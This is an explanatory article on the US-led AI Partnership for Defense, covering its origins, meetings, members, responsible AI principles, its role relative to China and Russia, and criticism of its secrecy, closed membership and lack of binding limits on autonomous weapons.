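# The AI Partnership for Defense: its strategic purpose, its critics and its influence

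## What is the AI Partnership for Defense?

The AI Partnership for Defense is a forum in which the defence institutions of 16 countries discuss their experience of adopting artificial intelligence. Official documents shorten the name to PfD or AI PfD. The US Department of Defense started it in September 2020 through its Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC), the office responsible for helping the rest of the Pentagon adopt AI. The JAIC's successor, the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), took over the forum in 2022. Members met eleven times between September 2020 and June 2025, nearly always online. The forum has no treaty or other negotiated agreement behind it, so members have no legal duty to build, share or give up anything.

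### How it started and how it works

The idea grew out of smaller talks between the JAIC and individual friendly countries, according to Defense News' *For US and allies, prepping for AI warfare starts with the data* (2021). Stephanie Culberson, who led the JAIC's international work, noticed that the other defence ministries, like the Pentagon, struggled to scale up AI projects, train staff and overcome their own institutions' resistance to new technology. She proposed that they work on these problems together. Mark Esper, then Secretary of Defense, announced the Partnership in a speech. The delegations then held their first meeting on 15 and 16 September 2020 and issued a joint statement.

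The JAIC (2020) expected the forum to grow within a year and to produce possible frameworks and tools for sharing data and developing systems cooperatively. By February 2021, Culberson was describing more modest plans to Defense News. Members were trying to become "AI-ready" rather than developing AI systems together. This mostly meant learning to store and handle their data properly. Culberson gave the example of Afghanistan, and plainly thought that if the allies had to fight there again, they would no longer have the data from the previous twenty years. The goal for the next two years was to build a solid foundation and find a way to assess whether a member was ready. Members might jointly develop a tool for pooling data a few years later.

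The meetings resemble a professional conference more than a negotiation. Officials give short talks on how their ministry tackled a problem, and the group then discusses case studies at roundtables. At the second meeting, the delegations also worked through scenarios about data problems "from the back office to the front lines", according to a JAIC spokesman quoted in Nextgov's *Pentagon’s AI Center Steers International Forum to Advance Military Tech Cooperation* (2021). Culberson wanted the discussions to be less rigid than is usual in military diplomacy, and did not want the forum to be "just" the United States projecting its own views.

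### Members

Thirteen countries took part at the start: Australia, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, France, Israel, Japan, Norway, South Korea, Sweden, the United Kingdom and the United States. The JAIC's first release mentions thirteen countries but lists only twelve delegations, leaving out the American hosts. Defense One's *France, Israel, S. Korea, Japan, Others Join Pentagon’s AI Partnership* (2020) has the full list.

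Germany, the Netherlands and Singapore joined in May 2021, in time for the third meeting (JAIC, *DoD Joint AI Center Facilitates Third International AI Dialogue for Defense*, 2021). Culberson had spoken of an "open door" a few months earlier, though the members wanted to agree on admission standards before admitting anyone else. The number of members appears not to have changed since May 2021, as the CDAO (2025) still counted 16 in its report on the eleventh meeting.

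The Partnership is separate from NATO. Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore and South Korea are outside the alliance, and Finland and Sweden joined it only after joining the Partnership. Member countries send delegations from only part of their governments. The British delegation in October 2021, for example, included people from the defence ministry's science laboratory, its new Defence AI Centre and its policy unit for AI and autonomy, and the British Defence Staff in Washington coordinated them, according to the UK Ministry of Defence's *UK MOD host international AI Defence partnership forum* (2021).

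### Responsible AI, interoperability and autonomous weapons

"Responsible AI" is the Pentagon's term for developing and using military AI under stated ethical principles, with testing and oversight. The principles came first. The Pentagon formally adopted five of them in February 2020, seven months before the Partnership met, as the Department of Defense's *DOD Adopts 5 Principles of Artificial Intelligence Ethics* reports. The official wording is in the Department of Defense's *A Closer Look*, and AQMEN's *US Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence* (2021), from a British research network, reprints it. In short:

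- *Responsible*: staff exercise "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and remain answerable for how they develop, deploy and use AI.
- *Equitable*: the department takes deliberate steps to keep unintended bias in its AI to a minimum.
- *Traceable*: the people concerned understand the technology and how it came about, with methods, data sources and documentation that others can audit.
- *Reliable*: each AI capability has explicit, well-defined uses, and the department tests its safety, security and effectiveness within those uses for as long as it is in service.
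- *Governable*: engineers design systems so that it is possible to detect and avoid unintended consequences, and to switch off a deployed system that misbehaves.

All five rules concern how the Pentagon builds and runs AI. None rules out a type of weapon, and they are the American department's own rules, which other members may copy or ignore. In June 2022, Kathleen Hicks, then Deputy Secretary of Defense, signed a strategy for putting responsible AI into effect, and a toolkit for project teams followed in November 2023. The CDAO's list of posts includes both.

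It is harder to tell how much influence the principles have today. On 9 January 2026, Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth ordered a new policy requiring AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) interprets the order as implying that the department would reassess its earlier restraints. It is unclear whether that reassessment would include the five principles.

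Interoperability is the ability of different countries' forces and systems to work together and exchange information. Traditionally, this meant things like armies having compatible radios. With AI, the difficulty starts earlier, in the data. If two air forces record engine faults in different ways, a program trained on one set of records may be of little use on the other. Defense News mentioned predicting faults from shared sensor data as one of the partnership's future projects, along with better planning of shipments and supplies. On a larger scale, the US armed services were building networks to connect sensors with weapons, such as the Army's Project Convergence, and hoped that early work with allies would make it easier to connect allied forces later.

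At the third meeting, Culberson used "interoperability" in a broader sense. In the JAIC's account, it also requires organisational reforms, new policies and ideas about how to fight, joint infrastructure and, in particular, "a shared ethical framework". This is why responsible AI and interoperability appear together in so many of the forum's releases. An ally whose own rules forbid it to rely on an untested system cannot use that system in a coalition, even if the technical connection works well.

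Lethal autonomous weapons are weapons that, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action, though states have not agreed on a definition. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) describes them as systems that use sensors and algorithms to identify a target and then destroy it without manual human control. They are expected to have an advantage where communications are poor or jammed, because they don't need a link to an operator. The Congressional Research Service notes that, contrary to a number of news reports, US policy does not prohibit developing or using them.

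Most of the topics the Partnership is known to discuss have little to do with such weapons. The closest topic in the published record came up at the eleventh meeting, where speakers covered successes and problems with "AI and mission autonomy". The CDAO did not explain the phrase, which could equally refer to a supply drone or an armed one.

### The meetings

| No. | Date | Host | Theme |
|---|---|---|---|
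| 1 | 15–16 September 2020 | JAIC | Ethics principles |
| 2 | January 2021 | JAIC | Data readiness |
| 3 | 26–27 May 2021 | JAIC | Workforce |
| 4 | 20–21 October 2021 | UK Ministry of Defence | AI governance |
| 5 | 2–3 March 2022 | Canada's defence department and armed forces | Partnerships with industry and academia |
| 6 | Between March 2022 and June 2023 | No public record found | No public record found |
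| 7 | 7–8 June 2023 | CDAO and Norway's defence ministry | High-quality data |
| 8 | Between June 2023 and April 2024 | No public record found | No public record found |
| 9 | 10–11 April 2024 | CDAO | Acquisition and partnerships |
| 10 | 28 October 2024 | CDAO, in Reston, Virginia | Putting responsible AI into practice |
| 11 | 25 June 2025 | CDAO | AI use cases |

Three other members, Britain, Canada and Norway, have helped host meetings. Hosting an online meeting seems to mean mainly drawing up the programme, judging by Culberson's thanks to the British team for "an excellent agenda" in the JAIC's *DoD Joint AI Center participates in the fourth International AI Dialogue*. Canada ran the fifth meeting, on how defence ministries can work with companies and universities that do not normally supply them. Lieutenant General Michael Groen, the JAIC's director, explained in the JAIC's *DoD Joint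 AI Center Holds fifth International Dialogue for AI in Defense* (2022) that the military had to go to the private sector, universities and civil society because they were largely driving the AI revolution. Norway co-hosted the seventh, which its defence minister opened with the CDAO's chief. According to the CDAO, the agenda was technical, with sessions on labelling data and on frameworks for judging its quality.

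The tenth meeting, the first held in person, was part of a three-day event on responsible AI at a hotel outside Washington. The delegates held panel discussions and tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through how they would respond to an imagined situation. The CDAO's *In-Person PfD on RAI Ignites Engagement* (2024) calls this a "confidential setting".

For the sixth and eighth meetings there is only the numbering to go on. The fifth took place in March 2022 and the seventh in June 2023, so the sixth fell somewhere between, and the same reasoning places the eighth between June 2023 and April 2024. One clue bears on the eighth. In August 2023, reporting on the seventh meeting, the CDAO listed the forum's topics so far as ethics, data readiness, partnerships and human capital. The list that the CDAO (2024) gave for the ninth meeting has a new item, command and control, meaning the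 way commanders direct their forces, and no meeting with a known theme accounts for it. The eighth may well have been about that. But neither list claims to be complete, so this is a guess. (The date of the ninth meeting has an oddity of its own: the release bears the date 4 April 2024 and describes, in the past tense, a meeting on 10 and 11 April.)

In early 2021, the members planned to meet three times a year. They did so that year, but it is the only year with three recorded meetings. The first five meetings took place over about a year and a half, and the next six over more than three years.

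### Its home in the Pentagon, and where it stands now

The CDAO, the successor to the JAIC, runs the Partnership. The Pentagon announced the office in late 2021 and had it fully working in 2022, after merging the JAIC with several other data and software offices, according to DefenseScoop. It then reported directly to Hicks, the department's second-ranking official. The Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD’s Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025) says that Hicks's successor, Steve Feinberg, placed it under the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering on 14 August 2025. The day before, the office had posted its report on the eleventh meeting.

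On 13 November 2026 the Pentagon, which now uses "Department of War" as a secondary title, renamed the CDAO the Super Intelligence Office (Newsroom America, *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office*, 2026). The change follows from an executive order of 29 September 2026, in which President Donald Trump told federal agencies to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". The order defines the new term as covering the same technologies as the old one (Military AI, *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'*, 2026), so the new name does not mean that the office has moved to more advanced systems.

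The effect of this on the Partnership is uncertain. The Pentagon promised that existing programmes, industry solicitations and "defense partnerships" would continue uninterrupted, but Newsroom America's account of the announcement does not mention the AI Partnership for Defense, and "defense partnerships" could equally refer to contractors. The office has also cut back its website. Its leadership page now shows only the head of the office and the principal deputy, while earlier versions showed more people, according to *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026). The page no longer shows who is responsible for international work.

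By early December 2026, more than 17 months after the eleventh meeting, no announcement of a twelfth had come to light. If no twelfth meeting took place, this is the longest pause in the forum's history, since even the fifth and seventh meetings were only 15 months apart. The forum may be dormant, or it may be meeting without publicity, so it is too early to conclude that the Partnership has ended. The sixth and eighth meetings evidently took place, but searches found no public trace of them, and the report on the eleventh appeared seven weeks late. The CDAO's list of posts, as it stood in January 2026, has nothing on the forum after that report, but the list is incomplete. It also omits the third and fourth meetings, which had their own releases, and the August 2025 move to Research and Engineering, which the CDAO (2025) announced elsewhere on the same site.

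## Was it meant as a counterweight to China and Russia?

Mark Esper announced the Partnership as part of a strategy for competing with China and Russia, so rivalry seems to have been a reason for starting it. The officials who ran the forum denied that they were trying to counter anyone, and published accounts of its meetings describe nothing directed against either country.

### The speech and the joint statement

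In his *Secretary of Defense Remarks for DOD Artificial Intelligence Symposium and Exposition* on 9 September 2020, Esper turned almost at once to America's "near-peer rivals", China and Russia. He said that Russia had announced AI-enabled systems for ground vehicles, aircraft, nuclear submarines and command and control, and that Chinese manufacturers were selling autonomous drones they claimed could carry out lethal strikes. He spent longer on how China monitors its own people, particularly Uyghurs and protesters in Hong Kong, and expected it to sell its surveillance technology to other autocratic governments.

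Esper spent three sentences on the Partnership much later in the speech, after describing the Pentagon's ethical principles and training courses. He did not say that it was meant to counter anyone, but both this passage and the earlier one refer to international norms. He had warned against giving ground to "revisionist powers intent on bending, breaking, or reshaping international rules and norms". He then presented the Partnership as one way the Pentagon was "shaping new international norms" for AI, and ended by promising to defend the existing rules together with allies. Anyone listening could reasonably conclude that the forum was part of the answer to China and Russia.

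The delegations' joint statement, issued a week later, reads very differently. They wrote of responsible use, cooperation and the need to "coordinate strategic messaging on AI policy", without mentioning a rival in any of these aims. "Strategic messaging" comes closest to hinting at one, but it could mean answering Chinese and Russian claims, agreeing on what to say in UN talks on autonomous weapons, or reassuring the public at home. No official explanation of the phrase is known.

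The JAIC did not name China or Russia in its release on the first meeting. It hoped that a coalition of "AI ready" militaries would "deter shared threats" and respond better to natural disasters. In its May 2021 release on the third meeting, the JAIC was a little more direct, arguing that allies needed to align their AI efforts because this was "an era of great power competition".

Mark Beall, the JAIC's head of strategy and policy, addressed the question head-on in Breaking Defense's *13 Nations Meet On Ethics For Military AI* (2020). "It's not about countering anybody," he said, adding that he would welcome it if America's competitors adopted responsible AI. He did not expect China or Russia to join any time soon. Beall had an obvious reason to say this, since some governments would have found it harder to join an openly anti-Chinese forum. But the way the JAIC found its members gives him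 some support. It had been in touch with 40 to 50 friendly countries, and the founders were those that responded most enthusiastically. India was not among them, as The Diplomat's *Pentagon Hosts Meeting on Ethical Use of Military AI* (2020) pointed out, although it belongs to the Quad, a grouping with the United States, Japan and Australia. A forum designed mainly to contain China would have had good reason to include India. (The JAIC may have asked and been turned down. The public record is silent on this.)

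### What outsiders made of it in 2020

The press immediately interpreted the partnership as a way to compete with China and Russia. Defense One's *New Pentagon Initiative Aims to Help Allies, Contractors Work Together on AI* opens with "To better compete with China and Russia", which is the reporter's phrase, not Esper's. The article also includes the first two expert reactions.

Martijn Rasser of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, applauded the move. He thought shaping global norms for technology was among the most important things the United States could do, and that it should do so with allies. He said differences between the allies might cause trouble at first, but shared democratic values would help overcome it. Rasser was not a disinterested judge. In December 2019, CNAS had recommended joint research with other countries and American leadership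 on AI norms, as The Diplomat noted.

Peter Singer, a strategist at the New America think tank, was more guarded. If there was an AI arms race, he wrote to Defense One, it was a contest between different ideas of what AI is for, in war and in society. In the Cold War, by contrast, a few countries competed to build the most and best of one technology. He said China had a clear idea and was exporting it, and the United States could not compete without "a different and compelling vision and one that involves our friends and allies". On this view, what the participating countries have to offer matters much more than how many there are.

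Rasser and Singer were both responding to a speech, before the forum had met. A few weeks later, Lena Trabucco, then a doctoral candidate and research assistant at the University of Copenhagen, wrote one of the few articles about the Partnership itself. Her *AI Partnership for Defense is a Step in the Right Direction* took it for granted that the United States had created the forum to stay ahead of China and Russia. She thought it might offer AI developers a "reliable alternative" to working with those two countries. She relied on Esper's speech for this, so her article interprets his motives but isn't separate evidence of them. She welcomed the Partnership, mainly because it would signal agreement among allies and bring more voices into the debate, but she saw three problems.

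One problem was "legal interoperability", meaning that the members have to work together while each obeys its own laws. Seven of the thirteen founders were European, and Trabucco expected EU rules on data to make sharing harder, perhaps so much that the members would need special agreements. No such agreements are publicly known, but neither is any pooling of data among the members, so the problem may not have come up yet.

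She also worried about the absence of some countries, especially Germany and the Netherlands. She thought it might be a sign of a deeper split in Europe, where France was keen on military AI and Germany preferred to stress AI's benefits to the economy and society. Germany and the Netherlands both joined in May 2021, though Italy, Poland and Spain are still not members. Germany's membership is weak evidence about the split, because joining a discussion forum committed it to very little.

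Finally, Trabucco found no coherent strategy beyond a list of shared values. She granted that this let the members deal with problems as they arose, but thought they would need something more concrete for the United States to become the preferred partner in military AI. As far as the public record shows, they have never published a strategy, so her criticism still stands.

### How strong is the argument for a counterweight?

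Nobody set the argument out in full, but Esper and his supporters seem to have had something like this in mind:

1. China and Russia are making progress in military AI and exporting it.
2. Countries that adopt a technology early shape the norms for its use.
3. The United States has many capable allies, and its rivals do not.
4. The values it shares with those allies make it the partner that others prefer.

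If all of this is true, it makes sense for the United States to bring its allies together and agree on principles with them before its rivals' practices spread.

The claim that China and Russia are making progress is hard to dispute now, but it was less clear in 2020. Esper's main Russian example was the fighting in Ukraine in 2014, where Russia combined drones, cyberattacks and artillery. That shows good coordination but not necessarily AI. Defense One remarked that this combination sounded a lot like the Pentagon's own plans for networked warfare. The analyst Elsa Kania wrote in a 2020 Brookings paper that outsiders could not judge with high confidence how mature China's military AI was.

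There is more evidence today. *AI Policies for Defense and Security* (Grantland, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026), a student report commissioned by the UN's disarmament research institute, describes Russian battlefield software that extracts coordinates from drone video and calculates firing data for artillery. In China, the state-owned arms maker Norinco presented an autonomous combat vehicle running on a DeepSeek model in early 2025, and military engineers are training AI to coordinate swarms of drones. None of these Chinese systems has been in combat, however. The Chinese government is open about its general aim, promising in a statement quoted in Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* to "advance military intelligentization", its term for building AI into the armed forces.

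The evidence on weapons exports is weaker. Esper gave one current example, the drones, and otherwise spoke of what he expected China to sell. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, cites an estimate that more than 100 countries buy surveillance and censorship equipment from China and Russia, receive training in it or imitate their methods. But that figure includes countries that only imitate those methods, and it concerns policing and censorship, which a forum of defence ministries can do little about.

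The claim that early adopters shape norms is more doubtful. Esper's example was the 1991 Gulf War, in which smart bombs, stealth aircraft and satellite navigation helped American forces defeat Iraq, but that victory doesn't show that the winner gets to write the rules. A better example is the Political Declaration, a non-binding American text of 2023 on military AI. The State Department persuaded more than 50 countries to join it, as three CNAS experts recalled in November 2025 in Breaking Defense's *To compete with China on military AI, US should set the standards*. But middle powers led the other main effort of those years, the REAIM summits on responsible military AI. The Netherlands, South Korea, Singapore and Spain hosted them, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation*. Willingness to do the diplomatic work seems to matter at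 least as much as being first with the technology.

The point about allies is the strongest part of the case. Stanley-Lockman (2021), in *Military AI Cooperation Toolbox*, calls the American network of allies and partners an "asymmetric asset", an advantage that rivals cannot easily match. China also attracts partners. Russia, Pakistan and Kazakhstan were among 29 countries that signed up to its new World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, according to PBS News' *China's Xi calls for more global efforts to guide AI*. It has since grown to 38 members, against 25 for Pax Silica, an American-led grouping on AI supply chains (The Next Web, *China’s AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose*). But the Chinese organisation deals with AI governance in general, and its members do not train to fight alongside one another, as many of America's allies do.

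*Allies and Artificial Intelligence* (2020), an article in the Texas National Security Review, argues, however, that AI can make coalitions harder to run. AI requires so much data and money that poorer allies may struggle to contribute. It also speeds up combat, which leaves governments less time to consult, and gives an enemy new ways to sow mistrust among allies. The Diplomat wrote in 2020 that it was unclear how far the partnership's members could discuss sensitive technology without breaking export control laws or giving away a military advantage. Five years later, the CNAS experts writing in Breaking Defense were still asking Washington to overhaul rules that prevent it from sharing technology "even with close allies".

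The alliances have also become less secure. *Allies and partners* (Scott and Pan, 2026), a brief for the Atlantic Council, describes decades-old alliances as "fraying". This matters more than any technical obstacle, because the case for a counterweight depends on the allies wanting to stand with the United States.

### Do the shared values still describe Pentagon policy?

In 2020, the United States built its offer around values. Esper named individual liberty, democracy, human rights and the rule of law, and said the Pentagon's ethical principles reinforced America's role as the "global security partner of choice". Esper served in Donald Trump's first administration, so the policy did not begin with the Democrats, although Joe Biden's administration took it much further.

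The language changed in July 2025, when Trump's AI Action Plan urged the armed forces to "aggressively adopt" AI, according to the German Marshall Fund's *From Divergence to Cooperation*. The plan also states that "too many" international efforts have promoted burdensome rules or "cultural agendas that do not align with American values", as Grantland and colleagues quote it. The plan still includes allies, but mostly as countries that should use American AI and adopt American export controls. In 2021, the JAIC had instead proposed working out a common ethical framework with them.

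In its dealings with AI companies, the Pentagon now refers to the law where it used to refer to ethics. After Hegseth's order of January 2026 on "any lawful use", it reached agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, to run their models on classified networks for "lawful operational use" (Fudan University's *Drawing the Line* (2026)). It left out Anthropic because of a dispute over safety restrictions on military use (Martin's *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic* (2026)). Respect for the law was always one of the shared values, but the principles of 2020 were meant to require more than that, since every state claims to act lawfully.

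Still, the Pentagon has kept parts of its earlier approach. The Action Plan calls for military AI to be "secure and reliable", and reliability is one of the five original principles. According to an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai, "assurance" and "accountability" are two of the four pillars of National Security Memorandum 11, a more recent presidential directive. There is no known announcement that the Pentagon has dropped the principles. In August 2025, the CDAO was still describing the Partnership as a forum of "like-minded" institutions.

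The partners may no longer be like-minded. At the REAIM summit in February 2026, the United States and China both declined to endorse the final document, *Pathways to Action*, a non-binding text on responsible military AI. Grantland and colleagues count 35 signatories among the 85 countries attending. These included at least six of America's fifteen partners in the forum, since the Free Press Journal's *US, China Skip Joint AI Warfare Pledge As Global Divide Deepens* lists Canada, Germany, France, Britain, the Netherlands and South Korea as signatories.

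This is the best evidence that the values premise has weakened, though it is easy to read too much into it. Most of the countries attending did not sign. Some delegates said that tension between the United States and Europe had made governments hesitant to sign joint agreements, according to UNN's *US and China refuse joint declaration on military AI use*. Even the Netherlands, which signed, felt the competitive pressure that Esper had described. Its defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, spoke of a "prisoner's dilemma" in which governments want responsible limits but do not want to restrict themselves while Russia and China are "moving very fast".

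The technical half of responsible AI, which is about testing systems and making sure they work, seems to have survived. The other half, on which Singer's condition depended, held that democratic values were the reason to choose the United States over China. It has largely dropped out of American policy.

### Reactions in China and Russia

No known Chinese government statement names the Partnership. A few Chinese academics have mentioned it and clearly regard it as directed against China.

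The plainest example is a report on the global governance of AI security from Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, Zhu and Su (2023), in *人工智能全球安全治理的发展态势与新动向*. They list the Partnership with the Quad and the Five Eyes intelligence alliance as mechanisms through which the United States is bringing AI into a system of small security groupings for containing China. They go on to describe what NATO, the Five Eyes and the Quad are doing, but say nothing further about the Partnership, so it is hard to tell how closely they had looked at it. (Zhu was an outside expert at the centre, and Su an undergraduate at another university, so this is some way from an official view.)

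Zhu and Su think that whoever first develops the language and techniques of "responsible AI" will find it easier to dominate international norms. Esper and Rasser believed much the same, but Zhu and Su see it as a reason for suspicion. They also argue that American officials are unfair to criticise China for publishing so little about its safeguards, since the country with the most advanced technology and the most experience of using it will naturally write its rules first.

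The other example is *美国军事战略的人工智能化趋势及其影响* (Liu and Li, 2024), a study of the growing role of AI in American military strategy by two scholars at Shanghai International Studies University. Liu and Li write that the JAIC used the Partnership to "rope in" allies and develop interconnected AI systems with them. They place it alongside NATO's AI strategy and AUKUS, the security pact between Australia, Britain and the United States. Their account makes the forum sound more substantial than it was, since Defense News had reported only that the members were working towards connected systems.

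Chinese officials have criticised the wider American approach. In March 2026, Foreign Ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning accused the US government of making large technology companies serve its geopolitical and military aims, according to China Daily. She was commenting on reports of planned cyber operations against China, not on the Partnership.

Two searches in Russian found no reaction to the Partnership from Russian officials or scholars. Moscow may have considered it unimportant, or commented somewhere the searches did not reach. The forum received little attention even in English, so finding nothing in Russian is not very surprising.

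## What are the objections to its secrecy, closed membership and lack of binding limits?

No arms-control or civil-society group appears to have criticised the Partnership by name, though this is based on a general search, which may have missed a few remarks, rather than a check of each group's publications. But these groups have criticised the wider American approach to military AI often and in detail, especially its preference for voluntary principles over a treaty.

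The objections to secrecy and closed membership below are therefore ones a critic could make from the public record. Well-known critics have objected to the lack of binding limits in other American policies, but their objection may not apply to the Partnership.

### Secrecy

The public record contains only one short joint statement by the members, issued after the first meeting, and brief press releases from the hosts, which give the theme, the main speakers and a few general remarks. No minutes or further agreed texts have come to light for any of the eleven meetings. Trabucco remarked as early as 2020 on how few details there were.

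A member of parliament in Norway or South Korea could not learn from these releases what their country's officials heard or whether those officials changed anything as a result. Outsiders also cannot judge the Pentagon's claims. In its release on the tenth meeting, the CDAO called the Partnership a "pivotal forum" for building AI readiness with other countries, but gave no example of anything the Partnership had changed.

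The official case for privacy, given in the same release, is that a "confidential setting" encourages candour about putting responsible AI into practice. This is plausible, because defence ministries can often learn most from each other's failures, such as a program that soldiers refused to use or a dataset that turned out to be worthless. Few officials would admit to these with journalists, suppliers and foreign intelligence services listening.

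But members can speak candidly as long as nobody publishes who said what. They could publish a list of lessons without naming the countries that learned them, and publishing the dates and themes of the sixth and eighth meetings would probably not make members less candid. The American government has been more open elsewhere, writing in a 2024 submission to the UN Secretary-General that it had published its AI principles, its responsible AI strategy and its toolkit partly to "encourage transparency internationally". This helps the Partnership's defenders a little, since much of the American material that members are likely to discuss is already public. It also suggests that the Pentagon could publish more about the meetings without revealing much of military value.

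### Closed membership

All 16 members are allies or close partners of the United States, and none is in Latin America, Africa or South Asia. No text of the partnership's admission standards appears to be public.

A small group of friendly countries is a sensible place to share experience, and the case for confidentiality depends on that sharing, because nobody would describe a failed project in front of Russian officers. But such a group is poorly suited to limiting weapons. If all 16 members promised never to use a certain kind of autonomous weapon, China and Russia could still build it, and the members would soon be under pressure to break their promise. This is the prisoner's dilemma that the Dutch defence minister described.

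Countries outside both camps matter too, because they also buy weapons and some are at war. Le Poidevin (2026), in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*, names Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East as the places where semi-autonomous weapons are causing most concern. Israel is the only Partnership member in those places.

The United States has made a similar argument itself. In its 2024 submission, it warned that efforts which leave out interested states "may lead to fragmentation and divergent approaches". It was defending the UN talks in Geneva as the right place to deal with autonomous weapons, and a forum that negotiates nothing can hardly fragment a negotiation. Still, by this standard the Partnership could not replace a wider forum. (No American official is known to have suggested that it should.)

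Some friendly countries are missing as well. In November 2026, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiations on rules for autonomous weapons, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). None of the seven is a member of the Partnership. There is no evidence that anyone kept them out. The JAIC started with the keenest countries, which may simply have favoured governments eager to adopt military AI over those worried about it.

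Stanley-Lockman, one of the few analysts to assess the Partnership itself, gives the best reply to the objection about membership. She argued in 2021 that the Partnership deserved attention "precisely because it is not a formally negotiated agreement" and could therefore include a broader selection of countries. Older arrangements for military science and technology heavily favoured Europe. For example, the United States had bilateral agreements on testing equipment with eleven countries, nine of them European, but not with Japan or South Korea. The Partnership included both, along with other countries outside NATO, without years of negotiation.

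Her argument is weaker now for two reasons. Finland and Sweden have since joined NATO, so the United States no longer needs the Partnership to work with them. She also expected the flexible format to let in more participants, but the known membership has not grown since she wrote. Even the wider membership she had in mind was limited to America's friends. Her argument is a good answer to anyone who thinks the United States should work only through its alliances, but it doesn't help with limits on weapons, which she was not writing about.

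### What treaty campaigners want

Campaigners want a legally binding treaty that bans some autonomous weapons and regulates the others. *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) reports that Human Rights Watch wants to ban weapons that operate without meaningful human control and weapons that target people. The group fears that such weapons could misidentify their targets and leave nobody accountable when an attack goes wrong. Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, would also ban systems that humans cannot adequately understand, predict or control.

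The campaign group Stop Killer Robots (2026) counts 130 countries in favour of a binding instrument. More than 70 had said they were ready to negotiate from a text that government experts had been drafting in Geneva.

Campaigners who criticise voluntary principles have mostly targeted the Political Declaration, which Bonnie Jenkins of the State Department presented in The Hague in February 2023. According to Breaking Defense's *‘Not the right time’* (2023), it condenses a decade of Pentagon policy, including the five ethical principles, into a framework that any country can use. It calls for clearly defined uses, human oversight, testing throughout a system's life and the ability to shut a system down. The original version also called for human control over nuclear weapons, which was the closest it came to a firm prohibition. CNAS (2024), in an otherwise favourable commentary, noted that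 this provision was later dropped.

Stop Killer Robots called the declaration "feeble" and "a significant step backwards". The Arms Control Association, an American advocacy group, found it "constructive but inadequate". Michael Klare, the secretary of its board, told Breaking Defense that the declaration usefully drew attention to the risks and that any system of control would have to cover the same issues. But he pointed out that nobody could enforce it, so a state could endorse the principles, claim to follow them and "violate them with impunity".

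Klare objects that voluntary principles achieve too little. Anyone who calls them a step backwards must believe that they do harm, presumably because governments can cite them as proof of action, which weakens the pressure for a treaty.

There is some evidence for this. In 2023, American officials said it was "not the right time" to negotiate a treaty. They said the voluntary good practices for autonomous weapons that the United States had proposed with five allies could be an intermediate step, and that the Political Declaration complemented that proposal. Edwards reports that by November 2026 the United States considered a new treaty unnecessary and proposed five more years of expert work on a non-binding instrument instead. The voluntary option had become an alternative to a treaty rather than a step towards one. This doesn't prove that the declaration caused the shift, because the administration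 had also changed, and a senior diplomat told Le Poidevin in September 2026 that the American position had hardened within the previous six months.

Klare's point applies equally to the REAIM summits, whose documents are also non-binding. The United States and China declined to endorse even the 2026 document. The summits do avoid the objections about secrecy and closed membership, because they are open to a wide range of states and to civil society.

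### The American case against a treaty

The United States mainly argues that the law already covers autonomous weapons. International humanitarian law, the body of rules for conduct in war, forbids attacks on civilians whatever weapon is used. In its 2024 submission, the United States stressed that this law places duties on people and states, not on machines. It also noted that armed forces have for decades used weapons that can select and engage targets themselves, such as the Phalanx gun system and Patriot missiles, which can shoot down incoming missiles faster than a human could. These examples show that autonomous weapons can be lawful and useful, but Breaking Defense mentions a 2003 incident in which an air defence system killed friendly pilots.

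American officials also think a ban could harm civilians. If it discouraged work on more precise "smart" weapons, armed forces would keep using "dumb" ones. And a treaty limited to autonomous weapons would not cover other dangers, such as a program that misidentifies a hospital as a military base and leads a human to fire on it.

Defining autonomous weapons is also difficult. A broad definition would include an ordinary landmine, which explodes without anyone deciding that it should. China has proposed a narrow one that covers only indiscriminate weapons that have no human oversight and can't be switched off, which would exclude almost every weapon a state might want to build.

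The two sides also disagree about the human role. Campaigners want "meaningful human control", while Pentagon policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The American submission gives the example of an operator who approves every recommended strike by reflex, and so has full control over the weapon but exercises little judgment. The Pentagon thinks better design and training can solve this problem. A joint civil-society statement published by Amnesty International USA is also sceptical of the "human in the loop", but its signatories do not trust the Pentagon to solve the problem. The statement rejects the idea that technical fixes like a human in the loop can at present prevent the devastating consequences of using AI to speed up attacks.

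The final argument against a ban is that rivals would cheat. Breaking Defense asked whether Russia and China would abide by one, and wrote that the United States feared a treaty would hobble the countries that complied. This is the reporter's wording, and the State Department statement quoted in the article relies on the problem of definition instead. The argument has some force, because software is easy to hide and a country that gave up a useful weapon would be worse off if its enemies secretly kept theirs. But a government that would break a treaty would also ignore a voluntary principle, so the risk of cheating is better seen as a reason to want inspections or to avoid giving up anything important.

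### The Review Conference of November 2026

States have mostly discussed autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 parties that bans or regulates weapons considered excessively injurious or indiscriminate. In 2026, the mandate of the CCW's expert group was about to run out, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres wanted negotiations on a new agreement to start by the end of the year. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), published four days before the CCW's Review Conference opened on 16 November, warned that failure to act would leave civilians "dangerously exposed".

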